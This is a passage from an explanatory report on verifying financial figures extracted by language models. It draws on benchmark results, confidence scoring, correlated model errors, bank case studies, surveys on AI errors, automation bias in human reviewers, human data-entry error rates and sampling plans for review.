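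*FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) tested accounting rules on the annual statements of 43 large American companies, with one number at a time changed by 0.5 to 20 per cent or more. A program with 15 rules found 52.8 per cent of the 1,942 planted errors and raised no false alarms on the unaltered statements. It found every error that broke a link between two statements, such as a mismatch in net income between the income statement and the cash flow statement, but only 14.2 per cent of the errors in comparisons between years. Raising the program's tolerance for mismatches from 0.01 to 1 per cent reduced the overall share of errors it found to 38.6 per cent.

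With 30 rules, the program found every error but also flagged every correct set of statements. One of the added rules treated capital expenditure as all of investing cash flow, which also includes spending on acquisitions. The test's design partly explains the clean record of the first 15 rules, because Panda chose relations that held in the data and used some of them to fill in missing figures.

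### Language models as reviewers

A language model could in principle judge which gaps matter, but Panda found that most models did so badly. Nine of 14 wrongly flagged at least 95 per cent of the correct statements, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 flagged all of them. GPT-4.1 usually got the arithmetic right. In one case, it added Cisco's cash, receivables and inventory to get 18.2 billion dollars and reported a conflict with total current assets of 35.0 billion, although the shortened statement had left out the other current assets. The prompt's checklist of simplified subtotals may have encouraged this kind of error.

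Claude Sonnet 4 found all 62 planted errors in its test without a false alarm, but some were easy to spot because they had decimals in statements that otherwise used whole millions. When the planted values were also whole numbers, it found 79 per cent of the errors.

*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of mistakes. Its benchmark, FinED-Bench, has 973 Chinese financial documents with 4,123 planted errors of 15 types. A model must quote the faulty sentence and name the type of error. GPT-4o had the highest F1, 48.3 per cent, followed by Qwen3-14B with 43.2 per cent. GPT-4o had generated and filtered the errors before experts checked them, which may have helped its score. Two second-year finance students scored 63.6 per cent on a sample of 100 documents.

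GPT-4o's results varied widely by type of error:

| Type of error | Flags that were correct | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit | 73.9% | 90.0% |
| Contradictory dates | 38.9% | 80.0% |
| Different values for the same figure | 9.5% | 60.0% |
| Wrong calculation | 6.3% | 22.2% |

A flag that picks out the right sentence but gives the wrong type counts as incorrect, so the first column somewhat understates performance. Even so, anyone following up GPT-4o's flags for conflicting figures would waste most of their effort. Once the figures are in a table, a program can make both of the last two comparisons exactly, so there is little reason to leave them to a model.

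The GPT-4o results date from May 2025. On a small English set of 56 documents, GPT-5 reached an F1 of 53.4 per cent and found half of the errors. The study by He and colleagues left out balance sheets and income statements, so neither result shows how well a model would review Tarnbrook's accounts.

### Comparison with another source or period

A second source can expose errors that leave the balance sheet balanced. Listed American companies file their accounts in XBRL, a format that attaches a machine-readable label to each figure. *VeriFin* (2026) describes a system that looks up the filed values, applies the relevant formula and compares the result with a model's answer. For Apple's 2025 financial year, filed revenue of 416,161 million dollars less cost of goods sold of 220,960 million gives a gross profit of 195,201 million. The system rejects any other answer and identifies the filed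 value or formula that the answer contradicts. A private borrower's scanned accounts usually have no such filing to check them against.

A comparison between sources has to allow for the precision of each one. If Tarnbrook's finance chief rounded revenue to the nearest ten million dollars, her "about one point two eight billion" could mean anything from 1,275 to 1,285 million, which includes the spreadsheet's figure. A test for exact equality would flag the two as a conflict, while a tolerance of 2 per cent would also accept the previous year's revenue. Even with the right range, the check would miss a small misreading such as 1,281.6 million.

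A program should compare two figures only if their definition, period and unit agree. No sensible tolerance can make an adjusted figure match a reported one. Tarnbrook's adjusted profit and its net loss, for example, differ by 99.3 million. The program can still check the adjusted profit if the company publishes a table of the adjustments. The restructuring charge explains 71.4 million of the difference, so the other adjustments should add up to 27.9 million.

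FinVision, the system that Huang and colleagues built, includes a check of this kind. When the same figure appears in a PDF and a spreadsheet, the system raises an alert if

|PDF value − spreadsheet value| / |spreadsheet value| > threshold

The user sets the threshold according to what counts as material, or large enough to affect a decision. If a spreadsheet also listed Tarnbrook's liabilities, the misread 6,178,200 would differ from the spreadsheet figure by 0.98 per cent and pass a 1 per cent threshold, although the balance sheet identity catches the error.

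In the test, the validator found conflicting figures in 31 of the 500 documents (6.2 per cent), and a manual review confirmed that all the conflicts were genuine. This is good evidence that its alerts deserve attention. Huang and colleagues do not report how many conflicts it missed or which threshold they used. "Genuine" seems to mean that the documents themselves disagreed. If so, the result shows that the validator can find inconsistent sources, but doesn't show whether it can find extraction errors.

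Comparing figures with those from an earlier period works best for catching scale errors, since equity recorded in single dollars instead of thousands would appear to have fallen by 99.9 per cent. The check is weak where figures change little, as with Tarnbrook's revenue, and it raises false alarms when a large change is real, such as a profit of 12.6 million becoming a loss of 48.3 million.

A more exact test compares the previous year's column in the new report with last year's report. If the figures differ, the model may have misread one or the company may have restated it, and a reviewer has to find out which.

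### A pointer to the place on the page

A pointer to a figure's source, such as a spreadsheet cell reference or a box around a number on a page, lets a reviewer check the figure in seconds. Software can also run OCR on the box and compare the result with the extracted value. An invented operating cash flow of 62.0 million would probably fail this check because the source contains no such number.

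Finding a number on the page is weak evidence that it is the right one. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from OCBC, the bank that also tested the pipeline for long scans, matched extracted values to OCR text. On advertising order forms, 97.9 per cent of the values extracted by the model Qwen3.6-27B appeared on the page, but only 63.3 per cent were correct. At least a third of the values were therefore on the page but wrong. Tarnbrook's restructuring charge, recorded as the net loss, would also pass this check. A stricter check also uses the number's row label and column heading.

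The pointer itself can be wrong. P M, Vignesh and colleagues (2026), in *VERDICT*, had Gemini 3 Flash extract values and a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-4B, locate each one on the page. These are the shares of fields it located correctly:

| Documents | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices and other business documents, similar to the training data | 42.1% | 85.2% |
| Shareholder notices, new to the model | 1.9% | 58.6% |
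| Foreign-agent registrations, new to the model | 42.1% | 69.9% |

An extracted value can be wrong even when its location is right, or the reverse. An error in the value alone is easier to resolve. If the box surrounds Tarnbrook's liabilities and the record has 6,178,200, the reviewer immediately sees that the page has 6,118,200. If the box is wrong, the reviewer has to search the page, or may approve a number that belongs to another field. P M and colleagues therefore give the value and its location separate confidence scores.

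### A second reading

Having a model reread a document misses many errors, because the model often repeats its own mistake. Jin and colleagues had two models read each document five times and used the AUROC to measure how well agreement between the readings separated correct fields from wrong ones. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct field gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Agreement had an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.73. Repetition could not reveal many of the errors because the wrong value was the same every time.

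Asking a model for the same data in a different way may help more than repeating the same prompt. In *Beyond Logprobs*, Kumar (2026) had GPT-4o read invoices with two prompts. One asked for the value of each field, which tends to produce invented values for missing fields. The other asked the model to list what the document contained, which tends to miss inconspicuous fields. Kumar then trained a classifier on OCR results, image sharpness, the agreement between the two readings and other signals. Its AUROC was 0.928, compared with 0.744 for five repeated readings. A version without the second reading still reached 0.911, so most of the gain came from the other signals.

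Kumar also reports 99.1 per cent accuracy on the 80 per cent of fields with the highest confidence. This cannot be right as stated, because only 73.4 per cent of the 267 test fields were correct, so even a perfect ranking could reach at most 91.7 per cent (73.4/80). Perhaps "80 per cent" refers only to the correct fields, but the result should not serve as an estimate of how much review a firm could skip.

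Checking figures with a different model is less independent than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

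Voting has the same weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that confident errors recurred across models from different providers.

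Checking figures with a second model can miss many errors if both models tend to misread the same fields. Suppose one model misreads 4,000 fields and a second model also misreads 2,000 of them, giving the same wrong value in 60 per cent of those cases. Comparing the two readings would then miss 1,200 errors. If the second model instead made errors independently on 1 per cent of fields, it would misread only 40 of the 4,000, so the comparison would miss at most 40 errors.

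These studies used questions with a few fixed options, but a blurred figure can be misread in many more ways. *Consensus Entropy* (2025), a method for checking OCR, relies on the observation that models' correct readings of an image converge while their errors diverge. Agreement between models is therefore probably better evidence that they read the digits correctly than that they chose the right figure. Two models may misread Tarnbrook's liabilities differently, but both may take revenue from the same wrong column because its heading is ambiguous.

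A classical OCR program may be more useful than another language model for rereading the page to check extracted figures. *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) compared OCR systems with multimodal models on printed Ancient Greek and Arabic. When characters on the page were altered, all five multimodal models strayed further from the printed text than either OCR system did, because OCR depends less on what the surrounding text makes likely. Financial print is very different, but the same reason probably applies.

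### The model's own confidence

Users can ask a model how confident it is in each value, but a high rating is rarely a safe reason to skip review. Khanmohammadi, Kaur and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on financial charts and documents in *Confidence Estimation for Financial Vision-Language Models in Chart and Document Understanding*. When the models rated their own answers, they gave 87 to 94 per cent of the wrong ones a confidence above 0.8, so a rule that accepted every answer above 0.8 would have missed most of the errors.

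A confidence score should rank correct answers above wrong ones, and it should be calibrated, so that about 90 per cent of the answers with a score of 0.9 are correct. Some of the simpler methods ranked answers fairly well but were badly calibrated. Classifiers trained on the models' internal states were better calibrated, but customers of commercial models cannot see those states. Even these classifiers could clear almost no answers on the hardest set, Chinese financial documents, at an error limit of 5 per cent. The models had answered only 34.5 per cent of those questions correctly, which limited how many answers any confidence score could correctly clear.

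Combining several checks works better. Jin and colleagues trained a classifier on the model's stated confidence, image quality, OCR agreement, the usual position of each field on similar pages, arithmetic rules and agreement with a second model. Using documents with known answers, they then set a threshold for automatic acceptance that kept the error rate below a chosen limit. These are the shares of fields that the full system accepted:

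| Errors allowed among accepted fields | Real invoices | Synthetic invoices | Advertising orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28.1% | 68.4% | 41.3% |
| 10% | 49.4% | 72.3% | 70.8% |
| 20% | 66.5% | 81.6% | 83.8% |

Checks based only on the models' stated confidence accepted at most 7.0 per cent of fields at the 10 per cent error limit. The improvement over this baseline is large, but the error limits are high for financial data. The models extracted 52 to 64 per cent of fields correctly, so a more accurate model should allow stricter limits or automatic acceptance of more fields.

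A threshold also depends on the documents used to set it. P M and colleagues measured an AUROC for values of 0.94 on familiar documents, but 0.61 and 0.78 on the two new kinds of form. Labelling about 120 fields from a new collection restored much of the lost performance for the location scores. A lender that starts receiving accounts in a new layout should therefore check a sample by hand before relying on an old threshold.

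Abstention means leaving a field for a person to fill in instead of returning a doubtful value. *SIEVES* (2026) proposes basing the decision to abstain partly on the image evidence a model supplies with its answer, so that poorly supported answers go to a reviewer. The record should distinguish "unreadable" from "not stated" so that reviewers know which missing values to look for on the page.

### A worked triage

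Suppose 10,000 documents contain 400,000 fields, of which 4,000 are wrong, as in the earlier example with 99 per cent accuracy. The checks flag 5 per cent of the fields, and those flags include 80 per cent of the errors:

| | Fields | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for review | 20,000 | 3,200 | 16% |
| Accepted automatically | 380,000 | 800 | 0.21% |
| Total | 400,000 | 4,000 | 1% |

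If reviewers correct every error they see, which they may not do in practice, 800 errors remain among the 380,000 accepted fields. At one minute per field, the review takes 333 hours, compared with 6,667 for checking every field. A random 5 per cent of fields would contain only 200 errors, so in this example the checks let reviewers find 16 times as many errors with the same amount of review. Most flags are still false alarms. When a balance sheet doesn't balance, for example, three figures go to the reviewer, though usually only one is wrong.

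The 80 per cent is an assumption. To measure its own rate, a firm has to check a random sample of the accepted fields as well as the flagged ones. At an error rate of 0.21 per cent, a sample of 2,000 accepted fields would contain about four errors, so a reliable estimate needs a larger sample or several months of results.

The sample also shows that arithmetic and OCR checks mostly catch wrong digits, so the remaining 800 errors may largely be real figures from the wrong period or with the wrong definition. Another check on the digits would catch few of these. If the model extracted the row label and column heading with every value, a program could test whether they match the request.

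## Evidence from financial firms and their human reviewers

Banks that use AI to process documents publish much more about the time it saves than about how many figures are still wrong afterwards.

### Time saved and accuracy shown

At Citigroup, an AI system has shortened the document review that comes before opening a US account in its services division, which serves institutional and corporate clients. Bautzer (2026), in *Citigroup says AI helps speed account openings and systems upgrades*, reports that the system cut the review by an hour, to 15 minutes, which implies that it used to take about 75 minutes and that the saving is 80 per cent. PYMNTS's *Citi Used AI to Shrink a 60-Minute Document Review to 15 Minutes* (2026) puts the saving at 75 per cent. Both accounts rely on Tim Ryan, the bank's head of technology, who has an interest in the project's success and gave Bautzer no accuracy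 figure.

Other lenders also report their gains in hours. First Internet Bank cut its compliance review of government-backed small-business loans from 8–10 hours to less than one, according to PYMNTS's *First Internet Bank Bets AI Means More Loans, Not Fewer People* (2026). Crosman (2026) reports in *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions* that the Canadian bank TD made mortgage decisions 15 hours faster with an AI agent that collects missing documents and verifies application data.

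A review can become faster because the software finds the right page for the reviewer, or because the reviewer has stopped reading the page. A bank can't tell which from the time saved alone, and would have to compare a sample of finished files with the original documents.

EY's *How AI modernizes commercial loan document review* (2026) describes a global bank that used AI to improve the accuracy, speed and consistency of its loan reviews, but EY's summary of the case gives no figures for any of the three. EY also has a commercial interest, because it sells a system that extracts and validates data from loan documents, advertised in Databricks' *Intelligent Loan Document Processing by EY*.

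The consulting company Cognizant built a system for another global bank. Cognizant's *Global bank processes complex documents 98% faster with generative AI* reports 96 per cent accuracy on more than 20 types of document, and a fall in average processing time from 30 minutes to 30 seconds. If the 96 per cent is the accuracy for each field and errors are independent, only about one in five documents with 40 fields would have no errors, so someone would have to check the output. At 15 seconds a field, checking 40 fields would take ten minutes, and the time saved would fall from 98 to 65 per cent.

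Sea.dev automates the entry of small borrowers' accounts. In *AI with Humans in the Loop*, Arderne, a co-founder of the company, reports that this work fell from 35 hours per analyst per month to two, with the same credit quality and with a person still reviewing every financial field. At 15 seconds a field, an analyst could review 480 fields in two hours, or 12 records of 40 fields each. The claim is therefore plausible for an analyst with about a dozen borrowers a month, but one with many more would have to review them very quickly. The number of errors that get past analysts also depends heavily on how many the AI makes, although Arderne calls whether it is 95 or 99.9 per cent accurate "the wrong question" because analysts correct its drafts.

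OCBC has been much more open. Han and colleagues tested its know-your-customer pipeline and reported the number of wrong fields, which another bank could use to plan its reviews.

Outside banking, *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) evaluated about 7,000 automatic checks of fields in 200 applications. On average, 76 per cent needed no human intervention. This figure includes results with obvious errors, such as a misplaced digit or wrong capitalisation, so it is not an accuracy rate. In accounts, a misplaced digit is often hard to notice, as with Tarnbrook's liabilities of 6,181,200 instead of 6,118,200. The evaluators also sorted the results after examining them, whereas a firm that wanted to skip human review of 76 per cent of its results would need to know in advance which ones were safe to skip.

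### What surveys can establish

In September 2026, the software company Macabacus published a survey titled *62% of financial services professionals say an AI-generated error has reached a client* (2026). In *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error*, Randall (2026) reports more carefully that 62 per cent believed an error had reached a client or an internal decision-maker in the past year, so some of those errors may never have left the firm. However, Randall presents the share of professionals as a share of firms in the headline.

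Many of the 62 per cent had no particular error in mind. According to Randall, 46 per cent of them chose "probably, but no one noticed". If that is right, about a third of all respondents had a firmer reason for their belief. But the 46 per cent may be a share of everyone surveyed, since the remaining 38 per cent were confident that no error had got through. In that case, only 16 per cent had a firmer reason.

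Macabacus surveyed its 75,000 users but did not state in its announcement how many responded. Users who had trouble with AI errors may have been more likely to answer. The company also had a reason to publicise the problem, because on the same day it launched a tool that uses AI to find mistakes in presentations, and it cited the 62 per cent figure in the announcement (Macabacus, 2026).

Even a perfect survey of this kind could not measure an error rate. Suppose a team sends out 200 documents a year and 0.5 per cent of them contain an AI error. The chance that it sends out at least one error is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. For a team that sends out only 20 documents, 5 per cent of which contain an error, the chance is 64 per cent. The second team's error rate is ten times as high, but both teams would be about equally likely to report an error. The reported errors may also be unrelated to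 extraction, because the survey covered AI-generated models and presentations in general.

The responses are better evidence about how people work. Randall reports that 85 per cent spend at least half an hour checking AI-generated material before it goes to a client. Only 23 per cent of firms have a full set of safeguards, including accuracy checks and structured reviews. Among junior staff, who often produce the material, 43 per cent said that AI had made them more confident in it, compared with 29 per cent of senior staff.

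In a survey by Workiva, which sells reporting software, 26 per cent of executives said that internal audits had detected AI errors that had already reached investors, other outsiders or the board (FM magazine, *AI errors and poor data quality fuel investor scrutiny*). The survey covered 2,272 professionals and 367 institutional investors, according to Compare the Cloud's *A Quarter of Finance Executives Have Watched AI Errors Reach Their Boards*. Reports of detected errors are stronger evidence than a belief that something probably went wrong, but they don't show how many errors there were.

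In the same survey, 84 per cent of executives were at least somewhat confident in the accuracy of AI output in annual reports without human review. That share and the 26 per cent who knew of an error that an audit had caught too late add up to 110 per cent, so if both describe the same group, at least one executive in ten belonged to both.

### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

Reviewers who see mostly correct output may stop looking closely, which researchers call automation complacency. Automation bias is the related tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over one's own judgement. In June 2026, American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* described growing concern among banks about both. In a poll of 230 US bank professionals by the information company Wolters Kluwer, 34 per cent named automation bias as the greatest human risk to their AI safeguards, making it the most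 common answer. The poll did not measure how often reviewers miss errors.

Patrick Hall of the George Washington University School of Business told American Banker that people are poor at finding very rare errors and lose interest in a task where nothing is ever wrong. By this reasoning, reviewers become less reliable as a model becomes more accurate. Hall also described the opposite problem, in which an agent prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person spends 11 hours verifying them.

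In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested 2,784 people recruited online on a task similar to checking extracted figures. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI," and participants had to decide whether the figure was correct. (Scope 3 covers indirect emissions, such as those from business travel.) The researchers had written the statements themselves so that they could control the errors.

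The first three tables were all right or all wrong, depending on the group. The other seven, which determined the scores, had four wrong suggestions and three right ones. Participants did much better on some kinds of suggestion than on others:

| Suggestion | Judged correctly | Similar case for Tarnbrook |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelt or invented number, such as one with confused digits | 82% | Liabilities of 6,113,200 instead of 6,118,200 |
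| Real number from the wrong year or scope | about 77% | Revenue from 2025 |
| Number that breaks the definition in the instructions | 31% | Adjusted profit recorded as net profit |
| Correct number that takes specialist knowledge to recognise | 21% | Net loss that a reviewer "corrects" to the adjusted profit |

This pattern is a problem for the triage example, because automatic checks had already caught most of the wrong digits there, and the errors that remain are largely the kind that participants also found hardest. However, each percentage comes from very few tables, and the participants were not accountants. A trained analyst would presumably know the difference between net and adjusted profit.

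People who had just seen three correct AI suggestions were no less careful than people who had seen three wrong ones, although three tables may be too few to produce complacency. A 75 pence bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect. Participants who were more sceptical of AI were more accurate, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong suggestions.

Participants also rejected fewer suggestions, and let more errors through, when rejecting one meant the extra work of entering the right value. They rejected fewer correct suggestions too, so their overall accuracy stayed at about two thirds. A firm more concerned about missed errors than about rejected correct values could let reviewers flag a doubtful figure with one click and have someone else find the correct value.

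Wrong AI suggestions can also mislead experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which made the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. Rating a mammogram takes judgement, so a suggestion probably influences a radiologist more than it would influence someone comparing two printed numbers.

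Reviewers can also miss omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that doctors in an earlier study caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients, and a similar share of the omissions.

Other studies have found little or no automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own work. Three of the nine did too, and they found much weaker evidence of bias than the other six. Many participants in those six were online workers with no stake in the result, like those in the experiment by Beck and colleagues. Credit analysts who have to defend a loan may therefore do better than these experiments suggest.

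None of this research covers errors as rare as those in a good extraction system. More than half of the scored suggestions in the emissions test were wrong, as were 30 per cent of the later suggestions in the mammogram test. In the triage example, 0.21 per cent of the automatically accepted fields are wrong. If Hall is right about rare errors, reviewers would catch a smaller share of errors in such a system than reviewers caught in the experiments.

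### The triage example with imperfect reviewers

In the triage example, automatic checks flagged 20,000 of 400,000 fields. The flagged fields contained 3,200 errors, and the checks missed another 800. If reviewers catch 70 per cent of the flagged errors, they correct 2,240 and miss 960. With the 800 unflagged errors, 1,760 remain, or 0.44 per cent of all fields.

An assumption of 70 per cent is reasonable but uncertain. Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, cite error rates of 16.4 to 30 per cent for human inspection in other fields. If those rates describe missed errors, inspectors caught 70 to 84 per cent. The doctors reviewing messages did far worse. At one minute per field for each reviewer, different plans give these results:

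| Plan | Share of errors caught by reviewers | Hours | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review flagged fields | 70% | 333 | 1,760 |
| Review flagged fields | 30% | 333 | 3,040 |
| Two independent reviews of flagged fields | 91% | 667 | 1,088 |
| Review every field | 70% | 6,667 | 1,200 |
| Review every field | 50% | 6,667 | 2,000 |

Reviewing every field takes 20 times as long as reviewing only the flagged ones and removes only 560 more errors, each requiring more than 11 hours of extra review. That gain assumes that reviewers stay equally alert. Errors make up 16 per cent of the flagged fields but only 1 per cent of all fields, so reviewers who check everything will find errors far less often. If they catch fewer than 56 per cent of the errors, a full review leaves more errors than a review of the flagged fields alone.

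Two independent reviews of the flagged fields do better than one review of everything, in a tenth of the time. This estimate multiplies the two reviewers' miss rates (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09), which is too optimistic if both overlook the same errors, as they probably will when the problem is a definition that neither knows well. The second reviewer should at least not see the first one's decision.

Reviewers can also introduce errors. If they wrongly change 1 per cent of the 16,800 correct fields that were flagged, they add 168 errors, and the total rises from 1,760 to 1,928.

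### Error rates of people who enter data by hand

People also make mistakes when they copy figures without a model, so perfection is the wrong standard for an extraction system. The most detailed measurements come from clinical research, where Garza and colleagues pooled results from papers published between 1978 and 2008. In single entry, one person types the data from a form. In double entry, two people type it separately and a third resolves the differences. Record abstraction means finding the information in a patient's medical record. Applied to the example's 10,000 documents of 40 fields each, the pooled rates give these results, with errors again treated as independent:

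| Method | Error rate per field | Errors in 400,000 fields | Documents with no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double entry | 0.14% | 560 | 95% |
| Single entry | 0.29% | 1,160 | 89% |
| Optical scanning | 0.74% | 2,960 | 74% |
| Record abstraction | 6.57% | 26,280 | 7% |
| Model in the triage example, before review | 1% | 4,000 | 67% |

The model makes more than three times as many errors as a single typist but far fewer than people who search medical records. The fair comparison depends on the job. Copying revenue from a named cell in Tarnbrook's spreadsheet resembles typing from a form. Finding a borrower's short-term debt in a 200-page file is more like searching medical records, because the person has to locate the figure and decide whether it fits the definition. The best combination in Klees and Eber's test of loan applications got 3.5 per cent of fields wrong, a rate between those of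 the single typist and the people searching medical records.

After reviewers check the flagged fields, the example still has 1,760 errors, more than the 1,160 expected from single entry. To match a single typist, reviewers would have to catch 89 per cent of the flagged errors instead of 70.

The individual results behind the pooled rates ranged from 2 to 2,784 errors per 10,000 fields, and Garza and colleagues note that different ways of counting can change a rate by a factor of two or more. The optical scanning figure comes from programs at least 18 years old. *Text data extraction for a prospective, research-focused data mart* reports six errors in 1,100 values after double entry, or 0.5 per cent, which is several times the pooled rate. Two of the six were wrong patient record numbers and two were wrong dates, so people also attach correct results to the wrong case or period. For systematic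 reviews of medical research, where people extract findings from journal articles, *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant* cites an error rate of about 30 per cent, but that study counted any small discrepancy from the reference as an error.

Direct comparisons between models and people on financial documents are rare. In Databricks' test on Treasury bulletins, AI agents scored higher than people who had helped write the benchmark, but the questions also required searching and calculation, so the scores don't measure extraction alone.

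The pattern of errors matters as well as the number. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which errors were fairly random when people labelled data alone but more systematic when they corrected a machine's suggestions. A model that misreads how Tarnbrook labels its financial years could get the period wrong in every report, which would distort a trend much more than random typing errors in a few unrelated figures. But a systematic error is easier to remove once someone has noticed it.

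### Who is responsible for a wrong figure

In the United States, section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify its annual and quarterly reports, and section 404 requires management to assess the controls over its financial reporting. The UK's Companies Act 2006 forbids directors from approving accounts unless they are satisfied that the accounts give a true and fair view. The EU's Accounting Directive makes a company's board members collectively responsible for its financial statements. None of these laws exempts figures that a model extracted or specifies what share of them a person must check.

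These laws cover a company's own accounts. A lender that extracts figures from a borrower's accounts is subject to banking supervision, which also covers the quality of its data. Bautzer reports that the US Federal Reserve and Office of the Comptroller of the Currency ordered Citigroup in 2020 to correct inaccuracies in its regulatory data, among other things, and that both orders still apply. UK regulators can hold a senior manager of a financial firm personally responsible for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. A measured error rate and a record of reviews would presumably help a manager's defence more than evidence only that a person had clicked "approve".

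The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be overseen by people who can remain aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the output. The high-risk category includes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, but a tool that only copies figures from company accounts will usually fall outside it.

Banks seem to leave the most important figures to people. An adviser quoted in Thomson Reuters' *Banks are using AI to review loans* says most banks use AI for specific tasks, such as refreshing a credit score, rather than to produce the final reserve for expected losses.

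### Measuring the reviewers

A firm can estimate what share of errors its reviewers catch by planting some. Leigh Coney, a consultant quoted by American Banker, recommends inserting errors into AI output from time to time and sharing the results anonymously with the team. If reviewers catch 140 of 200 planted errors, their catch rate is 70 per cent, plus or minus about six points. The planted errors should include wrong periods and definitions as well as wrong digits, or the measured rate will be too high. Planting errors also gives reviewers something to find, which may help them stay alert. The firm must remove any planted errors that reviewers miss.

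Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proposes recording whether the reviewer corrects an error, accepts an error, changes a correct value or passes an unclear case to someone else. The framework has not been tested on real reviewers, but these records would show both missed errors and unnecessary changes. Lonkar also specifies what a reviewer should see. For Tarnbrook's net loss, that would include an image of the relevant part of the spreadsheet, the printed text "(48.3)", the value −48.3 million, the row and column headings, the model's confidence and the result of any automatic check. Showing the printed text beside the converted value makes a lost minus sign much easier to notice.

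Sampling can show whether the automatically accepted fields are good enough, but finding no errors does not prove that there are none. If the true error rate is p, the chance of drawing n fields without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives an upper limit of roughly:

p ≈ 3 / n

If reviewers find no errors in a sample of 300 fields, the error rate could therefore still be as high as 1 per cent. Lowering that limit to 0.1 per cent takes 3,000 fields with no errors found. If reviewers notice only 70 per cent of errors, the limit rises to 4.3/n for a sample of n fields, or 1.4 per cent for 300. The sample should also cover many documents. Errors on the same page often have the same cause, so 300 fields from eight reports provide little evidence about the other reports.

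The table below matches common types of figure to the human check that the evidence seems to justify. It assumes that the firm uses a leading current model and has measured the model's error rate on similar documents. A person should also check any figure that fails an automatic check or could change a major decision on its own.

| Figure and source | Human check | What the reviewer should compare |
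|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet or digital PDF figure that matches a separate filing in value, unit, period and definition | None beyond automatic checks | – |
| Printed figure in a digital PDF table, with no second source | Sample | Row label, column heading, unit and sign |
| Clean scan on which the totals add up | Sample | Digits, unit and period |
| Faded, creased or photographed page | Every item | Each digit with the original page |
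| List of loans or transactions whose row count and total match the source | Sample | Individual rows |
| List with no total or row count | Every item | Missing and duplicate rows |
| Figure that depends on a definition, such as adjusted profit or short-term debt | Every item | Notes that define the measure |
| Value estimated from a chart without printed numbers | Every item | Axis, and a printed source if there is one |
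| Figure from a call that agrees with the press release | Sample | Recording at the timestamp |
| Figure that appears only in a call | Every item | Recording, speaker and any later correction |
| Figure that an agent found in a large collection | Every item | Date of the document and later revisions |
| Field marked "not stated" | Sample | Notes and pages the model may have missed |
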